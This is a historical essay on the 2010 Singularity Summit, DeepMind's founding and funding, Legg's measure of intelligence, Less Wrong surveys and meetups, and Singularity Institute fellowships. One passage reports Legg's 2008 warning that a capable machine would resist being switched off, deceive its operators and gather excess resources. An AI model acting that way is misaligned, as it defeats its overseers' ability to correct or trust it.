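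The Independent described a livelier conference than the press release did. The biophysicist Gregory Stock showed pictures of mating worms, beetles, squid and flies, then said that humanity was becoming a "planetary superorganism". Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable computers, played "House of the Rising Sun" on jets of water.

Speakers discussed how soon a brain could be copied. Kurzweil told the audience that a full simulation was two decades away. According to the press release, the neurobiologist Terry Sejnowski thought people were ten years from being able to upload themselves, though nobody had done so by 2020. He debated the prospect with the biologist Dennis Bray, whose own talk was called "What Cells Can Do That Robots Can't".

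Only a small part of the programme dealt with danger from AI. Yudkowsky spoke on "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism" and Goertzel on using AI against ageing. Both also sat on a panel about narrow and general intelligence, with Legg and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as playing chess, and researchers disagreed about what more a general one would need. Tooby is known for arguing that the human mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem our ancestors faced. If he is right, what looks like general ability may be a large collection of narrow abilities, and engineers may have to build them one at a time. That would make a hard takeoff less likely, because no single improvement would improve the whole system.

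Legg took the opposite approach, defining general intelligence without reference to an agent's parts. Goertzel, who was building an AGI called OpenCog, told The Independent that he would not be shocked by a Singularity in 2015, or amazed if it took until 2100. Two months later he published his objections to the institute's main argument.

### Hassabis's middle way

Hassabis had been the world's second-best chess player in his age group. As a teenager he programmed the successful computer game Theme Park, and later he ran a games studio, Elixir, which he closed in 2005. He then earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. This suggested that the brain uses some of the same machinery to remember and to imagine.

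Hodson describes Hassabis's talk in detail in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*. Hassabis began by rejecting two established ways of pursuing AGI. In symbolic AI, popular in the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tried to write down all the rules that a thinking system would need. Hassabis thought the brain's workings were too subtle to describe this way. Other researchers hoped to reproduce the brain's physical network in a computer. Hassabis compared the size of that task to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought it aimed at the wrong level, just as someone would learn little about how Microsoft Excel works by opening a computer and watching the transistors.

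He proposed that researchers find the general methods the brain uses to process information, and then write programs that use the same methods, whatever hardware they run on. Brain scanners that record activity while a person performs a task had begun to make this practical. His main example was sleep. Recent studies indicated that the sleeping brain replays the day's experiences and draws general lessons from them, and he thought AI researchers should build systems that did something similar.

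The programme called this "a new approach to AGI". It had an obvious attraction for an audience that had just heard Kurzweil and Sejnowski talk about copying brains, because it did not require a complete map of the brain first. But it gave no rule for telling which of the brain's methods matter, and a scan can show that a region is active without showing what it computes. Hodson also doubts that the science was as settled as Hassabis suggested, and notes that in 2018 an Australian team questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctorate.

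The example of replay proved useful, though. DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to get more of them. Its programs learned by going over stored experiences many times, much as Hassabis had described. A program that learns only from the latest moment trains on long runs of nearly identical situations and tends to lose what it learned earlier, and replay reduces both problems. DeepMind used this method to teach a system to play old Atari video games. Reinforcement learning was also part of AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016.

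In an interview at the summit, Hassabis said he still lacked a way for a computer to form a concept as rich as that of a city, with its size, crowds and cathedrals. He expected "some amazing breakthroughs by 2020", a vague forecast that proved more accurate than Sejnowski's.

### Legg's measure of intelligence

Legg's talk was titled "Universal measures of intelligence". He had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter, who had spoken at the 2009 summit in New York. Together they had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned that definition into a formula.

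An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An *environment* is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and with rewards, scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1. A maze, a card game and a stock market can all be environments. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it, so it measures how complex the environment is. Each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments for the same reason that scientists favour simple explanations, and the weights also keep the total finite, although there are infinitely many environments.

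A toy example with three environments shows how the formula works. The program lengths are invented, and a real board game would need a much longer program. The specialist plays the board game perfectly but presses buttons at random, while the generalist learns a little about everything.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of two buttons always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
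| The two buttons pay in turn | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A board game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The specialist scores 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0010, or about 0.079. The generalist scores 0.1125 + 0.0250 + 0.0003, or about 0.138, so it is the more intelligent of the two. This matches the ordinary judgement that a computer that can only play chess is not very intelligent, however well it plays.

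The measure is odd because simple environments dominate it, while most of what people admire as intelligence appears in complicated ones. In the same example, the board game can never contribute more than about 0.001 to an agent's total. An agent would gain more by raising its score on the first pair of buttons from 0.90 to 0.91 than by going from hopeless to perfect at the game.

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a ready-made command for the board game, the game might take 3 bits and the first pair of buttons 10. Swapping those two weights gives the specialist a score of about 0.141 and the generalist about 0.063, which reverses their ranking. The choice of language matters less for very long programs, because a translator between languages adds only a fixed number of bits. But short programs have most of the weight, and a difference of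 a few bits in their length can decide the result. No procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the measure.

Despite these faults, the definition was useful to people who wanted to build AGI. It gave "general" a precise meaning, and it implied a perfect agent, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, which would earn the highest possible score but need unlimited computing power. It also made clear that intelligence and good intentions are separate. V counts reward of any kind, so an agent with a very high score could be pursuing a goal that is terrible for people.

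### A chessboard in San Francisco

In Hodson's account of how the two men reached Thiel, the talk was an "alibi". Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the summit because he needed one minute with Thiel. The phrase "one minute" is Hodson's, since Hassabis refused to be interviewed, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously.

In *Ego, fear and money*, the New York Times reporters Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe Hassabis walking into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house and noticing a chessboard in the living room. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis told them. He knew that Thiel loved chess and thought it would be his "unique hook". The notes to an episode of DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) also credit chess with helping him raise money.

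Hassabis opened his conversation with Thiel, a strong chess player, by talking about the bishop and the knight, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Players usually value the two pieces equally, although they move differently. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move but stays on squares of one colour, while a knight makes short jumps and can eventually reach every square. Thiel agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis recalled that Thiel decided to invest at the first pitch, although Thiel had never put money into a company outside the United States.

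The party may have been the reception that a reporter from The Independent attended on the eve of the summit, in a home that Thiel had lent for the evening. The two reports place their parties near the Palace of Fine Arts or Marina Boulevard, which are close together, though one describes a town house and the other an apartment. If it was the same party, the pitch took place on the first day of the conference, and Thiel had already agreed to hear it when Hassabis gave his talk.

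Metz and colleagues say that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Mallaby (2026) gives Legg a larger part in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography based partly on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. According to *Book Review*, a post about the biography on the Millicosm blog, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel. Hodson names no go-between. These versions can all be true. Legg had known the scene for years and had argued with Yudkowsky in public in 2008, so he was the natural person to introduce Hassabis to him. Hassabis had been preparing for a year and already knew who Thiel was, so he needed only a well-timed introduction from Yudkowsky.

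Accounts differ more over who made the decision. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the podcaster Ferriss, Mallaby gave most of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund. Nosek had pushed the firm to invest in Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for another founder like Musk. Thiel was interested in DeepMind but kept his distance, and the other partners could not see why anyone would put such a company in London. Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings.

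His enthusiasm counted because Thiel let individual partners at the firm follow their own convictions. Most venture firms vote on investments, which lets a few doubters stop a strange proposal. Thiel thought voting would leave him with companies nobody objected to, and that these would never include the rare huge success that pays for all the failures. Hassabis may well remember correctly that Thiel said yes at once, but Nosek seems to have made sure the firm went through with the investment.

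### How much Thiel paid

Metz and colleagues report that Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the same figure in pounds and adds that DeepMind raised £2 million in total, which makes Thiel's share of the round 70 percent. Mallaby told Ferriss that the firm paid $2 million at a valuation of $4 million and so got half the company.

The difference between $2 million and $2.25 million could be rounding. The $4 million valuation is harder to reconcile with the other figures. At the exchange rate that Metz and colleagues use, £2 million was about $3.2 million. If the company was worth $4 million after the deal, the investors would have owned 80 percent of it, leaving 20 percent for three founders with a long and expensive project ahead of them. The figures make better sense if Mallaby's were in pounds and described the whole round. The investors would then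 have bought half of DeepMind for £2 million, and Thiel would have owned 35 percent of the company. This is a guess that only the company's records could confirm.

Jaan Tallinn did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round, although histories of the scene sometimes name him beside Thiel as one of its original funders. Tallinn has corrected this mistake himself. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. The mistake is easy to make because Tallinn was a major donor to the Singularity Institute in the same winter and his worries about AI were well known.

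Thiel's interest in DeepMind did not last. *Book review*, a Less Wrong post about Mallaby's biography, reports that he liked the company in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else did, and that by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understandably finds it bizarre to call DeepMind too mainstream in 2012. Founders Fund still invested in the third round but backed out of leading it at the last minute. Google later bought the company for $600 million according to Hodson, or $650 million according to Metz and colleagues. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000 percent.

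### What the summit added

DeepMind became a company on 15 November 2010, three months after the summit, but Hassabis already had its name and logo on the opening slide of his summit talk. He had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17. He met Legg in 2009 at UCL's Gatsby unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience where Legg held a research fellowship. Suleyman was the best friend of Hassabis's younger brother. If Hassabis really spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, he was already looking for money in the summer of 2009.

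Mallaby himself traces DeepMind to a different event. He told Ferriss that a lecture Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In it Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and said that it might do things people could not control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg turned the question back on them and giggled. (Mallaby calls the prediction "spot on", which is early for a forecast about 2030.)

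Legg's concern about danger was older still. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), which summarises Mallaby's book, Legg ended his 2008 thesis by warning that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, deceive its operators and gather more resources than its task required. This resembles the argument Omohundro made at the 2007 summit. The blog's second-hand account may sharpen the wording of the thesis, but it agrees with what Legg told Less Wrong in 2011, that AI was his "number one risk for this century". His partnership with Hassabis and his fear of AI therefore cannot have come from the 2010 conference.

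Hassabis was much less worried. At the summit he told The Independent that he was interested in the Singularity but was no singularitarian, and found the idea "a bit Californian". He said people were so far from building anything dangerous or sentient that they needed to do a lot more work before they could even analyse the dangers properly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Metz and colleagues that the founders "wholeheartedly believed" in 2010 that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. That claim fits Legg. Hassabis was looking for investors and had reasons to sound calm, but his remark to a reporter that weekend is still better evidence of his views than a description written thirteen years later. Mallaby, too, writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". He did come to share one of its ideas, that the safest way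 to build superintelligence was for a single group of elite scientists to do it, without rivals.

DeepMind found an investor through the summit at a time when few would have considered a company with no product, in a field that had disappointed its backers for decades. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to a real backer was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI was a matter of "finding God's algorithm". Thiel was an unusually promising person to ask because he had told the previous summit that he feared the Singularity would come too late, and the summit was a place where a stranger from London could approach him. Without him, Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere in a year or two. He might also have started smaller, or gone back to making games to pay for the research, a plan he was still considering years later.

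Through this connection, Hassabis met Musk at a conference that Thiel's firm organised about two years after the first investment. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine could follow people there. Musk soon invested. According to *Book Review*, he then boasted about his stake to Larry Page of Google, which drew Page's attention to DeepMind. Each step depended on luck and the people involved, and the summit deserves less credit for each one than for the step before.

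The founders made Google promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any AGI. *Book Review* judges the board a complete failure. According to the Less Wrong review of the biography, Suleyman, the founder with the weakest ties to the scene, pressed hardest for the board.

The institute's position was awkward. If Metz and colleagues are right, Yudkowsky introduced an AGI company to its first investor despite his caution about building superintelligence. Legg had warned him in 2008 that AGI would probably arrive before a theory of friendliness, and by the autumn of 2010 Legg was working on AGI himself.

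## Less Wrong and its Bay Area meetups

The Singularity Summit lasted two days a year. The rest of the time, people who cared about its subjects could argue about them on Less Wrong, and some soon wanted to meet in person.

### How the site worked

Registered users published essays, and other readers replied in threaded comments, where each reply appeared beneath the remark it answered so that several arguments could continue at once. Votes on a user's essays and comments added up to a score called karma. Voting made good material easier to find, though readers could as easily vote for a view they shared as for a sound argument.

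Most of what is known about Less Wrong's readers comes from surveys that the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote on the site as Yvain, ran in 2009, 2011 and 2012. In 2012, 46 percent of respondents had never posted anything, and only 102 people had published an essay in Main, the section for more substantial pieces.

The regulars had Yudkowsky's Sequences in common and used phrases from them as shorthand. "Saying oops" meant admitting a mistake outright instead of conceding it little by little. "Applause lights" were statements that win approval without asserting anything. Newcomers often found such conversations intimidating. But many Less Wrong readers had read little or none of the Sequences. In the 2011 survey, 253 respondents had read nearly all of them, while 323 had read none or had only glanced at them. A year later, 99 people learned from the survey form that the Sequences existed.

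In *Survey Results*, Yvain (2009) looked for signs that the canon changed people's minds. Respondents who had been around longest and read the most were more likely to accept two unusual ideas that Overcoming Bias had argued for. One was the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The other was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Persuasion could explain this, but so could selection, since readers who found the ideas absurd had less reason to stay. In 2011, however, the veterans were slightly less likely to believe in cryonics, and in 2012 Yvain found no effect.

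Less Wrong did not discuss AI at first. Timelines mentions an early ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, so the first readers must have come for other topics.

### How readers found it

In the 2011 survey, the largest group of respondents, 302 people, had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias. Another 259 had come through other blogs, 121 through friends, 96 through search engines and one through a class. Of these other blogs, respondents most often named Common Sense Atheism, which Muehlhauser had written before he joined the institute.

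The most unusual route to Less Wrong was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky serialized free online from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. In his version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry arrives at the school for wizards determined to test magic by experiment. The novel taught many of the same habits of thought as the Sequences, but through a humorous story.

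The serial brought in 196 of the respondents in 2011 and 262 in 2012, almost as many as had come from Overcoming Bias. In 2012, 659 people were up to date with it, more than twice as many as had read nearly all of the Sequences. According to Timelines, when the institute asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the institute, four named the story.

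### New York and the room off the lobby

The Bay Area meetups followed a model from New York. Hanson was in the city on 24 April 2009 for a conference on prediction markets, and he arranged an evening for readers of the two sites. About fifteen came. Later meetings were irregular until August, when the organiser, Jasen Murray, promised to be at a fixed place for at least two hours twice a month, whoever else turned up. This worked because enough people liked his company.

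In April 2010 Murray left to run the institute's programme for visiting fellows. His successor made the meetings weekly and moved most of them from a noisy diner to a private home. The group agreed to temporarily ban talk of AGI and Friendly AI, and turned to its members' practical problems. By the winter members were setting weekly goals in front of one another, greeting each other with hugs and going camping together. Almost all the newcomers were friends of existing members, and more of them were women.

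In the Bay Area, the summit gave Less Wrong readers an occasion to meet. They had held a meetup of a few hours at the 2009 summit, and for August 2010 they planned one that would last the whole conference. It would occupy a room next to the hotel lobby, with a sign reading "Less Wrong Meetup", where people could discuss the talks. Readers who had never met would already have the site in common. One reader asked whether someone who could not afford a summit ticket could come.

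### Seven people, then forty

The Berkeley group was then about a month old. In a March 2011 post to the site, its organiser, Lucas Sloan, wrote that seven people had come to his first meetup. Eight months later about 40 came, "a number that was beyond my wildest dreams". He was still dissatisfied, writing that he was friendly with everyone who attended but not friends with them.

Sloan blamed the size of the meetups first. Forty people broke up into about ten groups of four, and everyone kept drifting between conversations as their interest rose and fell. Some arithmetic supports him, since in groups of four, a person who wanted to talk with each of the 39 others would need at least 13 conversations. A meetup lasted about four hours, which leaves at most about 18 minutes for each. At the first meetup, all seven people had joined in a single conversation, and Sloan had found it more satisfying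 than anything since.

He also complained that the group met only once a month, since people can easily forget someone in that time. He thought that rare, formal meetings encouraged high-minded talk about rationality, whereas friendships grow out of personal small talk.

Sloan hoped to solve both problems by holding more meetups. From 23 March he would host a dinner every Wednesday at seven in the usual Berkeley Starbucks. From 24 March Shannon Friedman and Divia Melwani would host one every Thursday at Tortuga, in Mountain View, for people in the southern Bay Area. The monthly Saturday meetup would continue, mainly for newcomers, and a new mailing list would serve the whole region. Sloan reasoned that if people could come any week, they would feel less pressure to come to a particular dinner, and each dinner would be smaller.

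A reader pointed out that a weekly dinner with no topic might never feel urgent, because people could always go next week, and some might stop going at all. Sloan was relying on that lack of urgency to keep the dinners smaller, but if different people stayed away each time, the guests would still meet only once a month. The reader suggested giving some evenings a simple theme or an icebreaker, and the Mountain View hosts were rumoured to be planning games and themed evenings already. There were also practical obstacles. One student had an organic chemistry lab on Wednesdays at seven, and a reader in San Francisco would only reliably go to places near a train station.

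Sloan had heard enthusiastic reports from visitors to the New York group for two months, and he wanted Berkeley to have the same sense of being "a close-knit community of like-minded friends". But he was copying only New York's timetable. The New York group had started with a few people who enjoyed each other's company, met in a home and brought their own friends. The Berkeley meetups drew readers of a website to a coffee shop. New York also had Sloan's first problem. Its members had concluded that conversations between two or three people were the most useful, and they were about to split into three groups because they had outgrown their meeting place.

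The reports from New York also need some discounting, because they came from visitors and from an organiser who was urging readers to move there. One member admitted that people who tried the group and left rarely explained why. When the organiser reported that several members had ended old relationships and begun new ones within the group, a reader warned that it might be a cult. Yudkowsky replied that he was sick of hearing this whenever rationalists tried to cooperate as well as a model railway club, and claimed that rationality made the members more attractive partners. Another reader objected that any close group will produce couples, even if its members share only bad breath. The objection is right, and it also applies to the group's happiness, since lonely people who find a dozen good friends will be happier whether or not they have learned to reason better.

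### The surveys

Only a small part of the readership went to meetups. In a 2011 survey, 231 respondents had been to one anywhere in the world. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the published results.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Women | 3% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Students | – | 43% | 41% |
| Field is AI | – | 3.9% | 3.3% |
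| Median date of the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 | – |
| Likeliest catastrophe | – | Engineered pandemic (17.8%) | Engineered pandemic (23%) |
| Unfriendly AI | – | Second (16.5%) | Third (13.5%) |

About a third of respondents in 2011 were computer scientists, but only 43 people worked in AI. Libertarians, who had dominated the Extropians list, made up 45 percent of those who gave a readable answer about politics in 2009, but by 2011 liberals narrowly outnumbered them. A reader of *Survey Results* worried about having so many engineers. He suggested that they were used to designed systems and might go badly wrong with problems that nobody had designed.

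Yvain recruited respondents for the *2011 less wrong census survey* (Yvain, 2011) by posting a link on Less Wrong and promising an upvote to everyone who commented that they had taken part. The survey stayed open for 33 days, and several people who had previously only read the site created accounts to say they had filled it in.

The 2012 survey had almost exactly 1,200 respondents, but they chose themselves, so the usual margin of error of about three percentage points for a random sample of that size does not apply. Yvain knew people who had built their lives around the community but had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it. Another user counted 1,390 accounts that had written at least ten comments, while only about 600 respondents had ever commented.

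Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled a conference on machine intelligence that January for *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They collected only 35 forms, but they knew this was about 41 percent of the participants. Yvain could not calculate a response rate because nobody knew how many readers Less Wrong had.

Self-selected answers can still support some conclusions. Among respondents in 2011, men outnumbered women by more than ten to one. If half the readers had really been women, they would have had to be about a tenth as likely as men to respond, which is hard to believe. The answers are much weaker evidence on questions that people had a reason to skip, such as the one about IQ. Only 382 people gave an IQ in 2012, and their average was 139. Another 378 reported the result of a free online test, and their average was 126.

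The median date for the Singularity is uncertain for a different reason. Yvain asked for a year such that the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after it, and told people to leave the box blank if they thought it would never happen. No year fit this question for someone who gave the Singularity a 40 percent chance of ever happening. Some of these people left the box blank, while one wrote 2350, meaning the likeliest midpoint if it happened at all. The median therefore mixes dates that allow for the Singularity never happening with dates that assume it will, and leaves out people who were sure it never would. Even so, about three quarters of those who gave a date in 2011 chose 2050 or later, after Kurzweil's date of 2045.

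Some readers also suspected that an earlier question mentioning the year 2100 had caused anchoring, the tendency of a guess to drift towards a number the guesser has just seen. Yvain changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference. But one reader, who had seen the number in a discussion of anchoring in the comments, still wrote 2100 after trying hard to think of other years.

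Yvain also tested whether readers were well calibrated, that is, right as often as they expected to be. Each survey asked for a historical date and how confident the respondent was of being close.

| Question | Average confidence | Share who were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: patent on Edison's light bulb, within 5 years | 27% | 30% |
| 2011: Newton's *Principia*, within 15 years | 34% | 42% |
| 2012: birth of Thomas Bayes, within 20 years | 34% | About 16% |

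The 2012 result dismayed Yvain, especially because people with at least two years on the site and 100 karma did no better. He wondered whether it was a bad question, which is plausible. A misleading question would lead most respondents to the same error, so a thousand answers to it are not a thousand separate tests. Bayes was born in 1701, and the median guess was 1780, perhaps because the statistics named after him seem modern. The good results of 2009 and 2011 have the same weakness, and in no year did a comparison group of outsiders answer the same question. The surveys therefore cannot show whether Less Wrong had improved anyone's reasoning.

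### Was AI the readers' main worry?

In 2011 Yvain asked Less Wrong's readers which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic got 194 votes, unfriendly AI 180 and nuclear war 151. The gap between the first two is too small for their order to mean much. In 2012 the engineered pandemic rose to 272 votes, while AI fell to 160, behind environmental collapse. Most of Less Wrong's readers, like Thiel's audience at the 2009 summit, feared something else more than AI.

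One reader thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5 percent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. Another replied that if 83.5 percent had chosen AI, critics would have taken it as proof of groupthink. The reply is fair, and the answers count against the idea that readers simply repeated their founder's opinions. So does an earlier result from 2009, when 29 of the 114 people in *Survey Results* who had a view on the Singularity preferred Hanson's version to Yudkowsky's.

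But the question was about likelihood before a fixed date, so the answers might not reveal a serious worry about AI. In 2011, a quarter of those who gave a date for the Singularity put it in 2150 or later. They could consistently think superintelligence was the greatest danger humanity would ever face and still vote for a pandemic. Others might have thought an AI disaster was half as likely as a nuclear war but a thousand times worse, because a war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

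Several readers added that a friendly AI might be the best protection against all the other dangers. A sceptic asked how an unfriendly AI could be too weak to kill everyone if a friendly one was strong enough to save them. The reply was that it need not be weak. If other disasters will kill everyone by 2100 unless a friendly AI prevents them, and a friendly AI is no harder to build than an unfriendly one, then Friendly AI would be the most important thing to work on, even though AI might never be the most likely cause of extinction. The argument is consistent, but Legg had disputed the second assumption in 2008.

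In 2012 Yvain asked about donations, which are a harder test of concern than votes. At least three quarters of the 961 people who answered gave nothing to the institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality. The average was still $309 a year, or about $297,000 in total. The average and spread that Yvain reported are possible only if at least one person claimed to give about $50,000 or more. If that claim was serious, the institute depended on a very small number of its readers.

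## Fellowships, shared houses and rationality camps

A few Less Wrong readers spent a summer or a career working for the Singularity Institute, though most never gave it money. In the summer of 2009, fifteen readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, at the southern end of the Bay Area, to work on reducing existential risk. The institute had also taken summer interns in 2008, but in 2009 it kept inviting people after the summer ended.

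### The house in Santa Clara

Salamon handled the applications at first. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) asked for people who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about existential risk. Legal training, extraversion, a record of academic publishing and thinking differently from the site's typical reader each counted in an applicant's favour. Applicants emailed her their reasons for applying and some evidence of their skills. The institute provided room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no pay. She urged people to apply even if they doubted they were good enough, writing that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it".

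These terms suited students and people between jobs. One reader replied that a month without a salary would be hard to manage. Another asked why the institute was recruiting from a mostly amateur website rather than from Google, Intel or IBM. An eighteen-year-old who had just dropped out of high school wanted to know which skills to learn. Salamon suggested emailing her, saying that people seemed to choose better ways of reducing the risk when they talked with others.

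By 2010 fellows could stay for anything from a week to three months. After Murray took over the programme, the institute's staff told GiveWell that it cost about $15,000 a month, a rate that would come to more than a third of the institute's annual spending. The notes of that conversation are inconsistent about pay. In one sentence, every fellow received $1,500 a month on top of room and board; in another, only Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, did. The second version is more plausible, because paying ten fellows $1,500 each would have used up the whole $15,000 and left nothing for food.

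The fellows did whatever needed doing. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of his holiday there in 2009. He worked on the Singularity Summit's website, on academic papers and on The Uncertain Future, a site where visitors entered their own probabilities for various events and saw what these implied about the arrival of AI. A fellow who came for a month in 2010 taught someone to program in C, helped write a grant application and helped prepare that August's summit. He also drafted a paper on Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. He argued that AIs would face a version of this problem, especially as they grew more powerful. (His only complaint about the month was the sourdough bread.)

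Early in 2011 the fellows were also doing more theoretical work, trying to model friendliness and formalise a theory of how an agent should make decisions. The institute cared about decision theory because nobody can prove that an AI will stay friendly without first defining how it chooses. One of the institute's main questions was how to build a program that keeps rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. That is a hard problem for a visitor to work on in a few weeks, and the programme's short stays were better suited to editing, organising and drafting.

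Mike Blume, a long-term fellow, thought the programme existed mainly to improve the people in it. Kaj Sotala, another fellow, interviewed him in spring 2010 for an online diary Sotala kept as xuenay. In *Travel diary, days 38-47*, Blume says that Vassar compared the house to a university, and that it was meant to "seed" a community of capable people who would keep working on the problem.

Blume also says that when he arrived, the house had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive. He got his licence at 24 to help with the driving. People left dishes unwashed, but he liked being able to cook one pot of food for ten people, and there was interesting conversation at all hours. He set up a private copy of Less Wrong on the house's network, where the residents discussed their projects.

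Nobody told the fellows how to spend their days. Sotala admitted that he and some others had found this difficult, though he came to prefer it. That spring they introduced a points system that let people choose their own projects but indicated which would be most valuable.

### From reader to staff

Blume had been studying for a doctorate in experimental particle physics in Santa Barbara. He first read Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, which he found through links from a web comic and Reddit. He was still a Christian, and the posts on self-deception convinced him that he had been avoiding a question he could already answer. He then began writing on Less Wrong and became one of its more highly rated authors.

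Salamon proposed a meetup when she and Rayhawk passed through Santa Barbara. The next day she argued to Blume that, since billions of lives were at stake, someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them did as much good as someone who was sure to save millions. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara for the summer and never went back to his doctorate.

Salamon's arithmetic is correct, since a thousandth of seven billion is seven million, but nobody had measured the one-in-a-thousand chance. The next year's call for fellows, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), gave a reason to think that one person's chance might be fairly large. So few people were working on the problem that a newcomer could plausibly "tip the balance". A sceptic in the comments answered that nobody knew which way the balance would tip. The institute might frighten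 governments into rules that prevented small AI accidents, and the resulting complacency might allow a huge one. This objection is serious because the calculation works only if the chance of helping exceeds the chance of doing harm. If the two are equal, the expected benefit is zero regardless of how many lives are at stake.

Blume deferred to others on the danger. When Sotala asked about humanity's prospects, he replied that people smarter than he was put the chance of extinction at about 60 percent. He jokingly called this deference "aumanncy", after a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. It shows that two rational people who start from the same assumptions must have equal estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Blume's deference was reasonable for one person, but if ten housemates all defer to the same two or three thinkers, their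 agreement is not additional evidence.

In about a year he went from reader to fellow to prospective donor. He tried writing papers but found that others did it better, so he looked after the computers instead. By the time of the interview he was looking for a programming job, and he calculated that his salary could feed and house two or three full-time interns.

Others joined the staff. Louie Helm took over some of Blume's computer work in 2010, and Timelines credits him with writing the institute's 2012 progress reports. Sotala and Armstrong co-wrote the study of AI forecasts that Armstrong presented at the last summit.

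Muehlhauser rose fastest, from intern in April 2011 to executive director in November. By the end of May he was teaching at the institute's first camp. In August a Less Wrong post, "Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI", appealed for money on behalf of Muehlhauser, whose user name was Lukeprog. He could rise so quickly partly because the institute was tiny. Early that year it had four full-time employees, whose salaries ranged from about $36,000 for Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. By September Vassar, its president, had also co-founded the medical company for which he would soon leave the institute.

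### The camps of 2011

The fellows had left Santa Clara by the end of 2010. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, a reader about to visit San Francisco asked for the address and whether strangers were welcome. The first reply joked, "nice try unfriendly AI". The second explained that the programme was in temporary quarters and told him to contact Murray.

The programme closed in March 2011, and Murray's next project was much more tightly organised. The announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp*, offered ten weeks of training from the start of June, with room, board and airfare paid. Six days a week, participants would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise together. They would learn to bet at the right odds, to take account of what other people knew, and to draw, so that they would notice details they had previously missed. In "Rejection Therapy" they would make requests they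 knew people would refuse, which was meant to build social courage. Some would finish at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert.

Readers liked the idea but worried about its size. One calculated that ten weeks on the schedule of army basic training came to 660 hours, worth $5,280 at California's minimum wage. He advised the institute to run a one-week camp first, find out what went wrong and build up from there. Another asked whether people could opt out of particular exercises, because she did not consider herself bound to do anything she had not specifically agreed to. A third thought that any such immersion would have cult-like effects, so participants needed detailed information before they consented. A former fellow who knew Murray's plans replied that participants were meant to learn to bear fear and frustration, but that suffering was not part of the design.

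The announcement also promised A/B tests, in which each half of the group would do a different exercise and the organisers would compare the results. One commenter expected only ten to fifteen participants, and so small a group could show little. With six people in each half, one exercise would have to beat the other by about 1.8 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Few educational methods differ by nearly that much.

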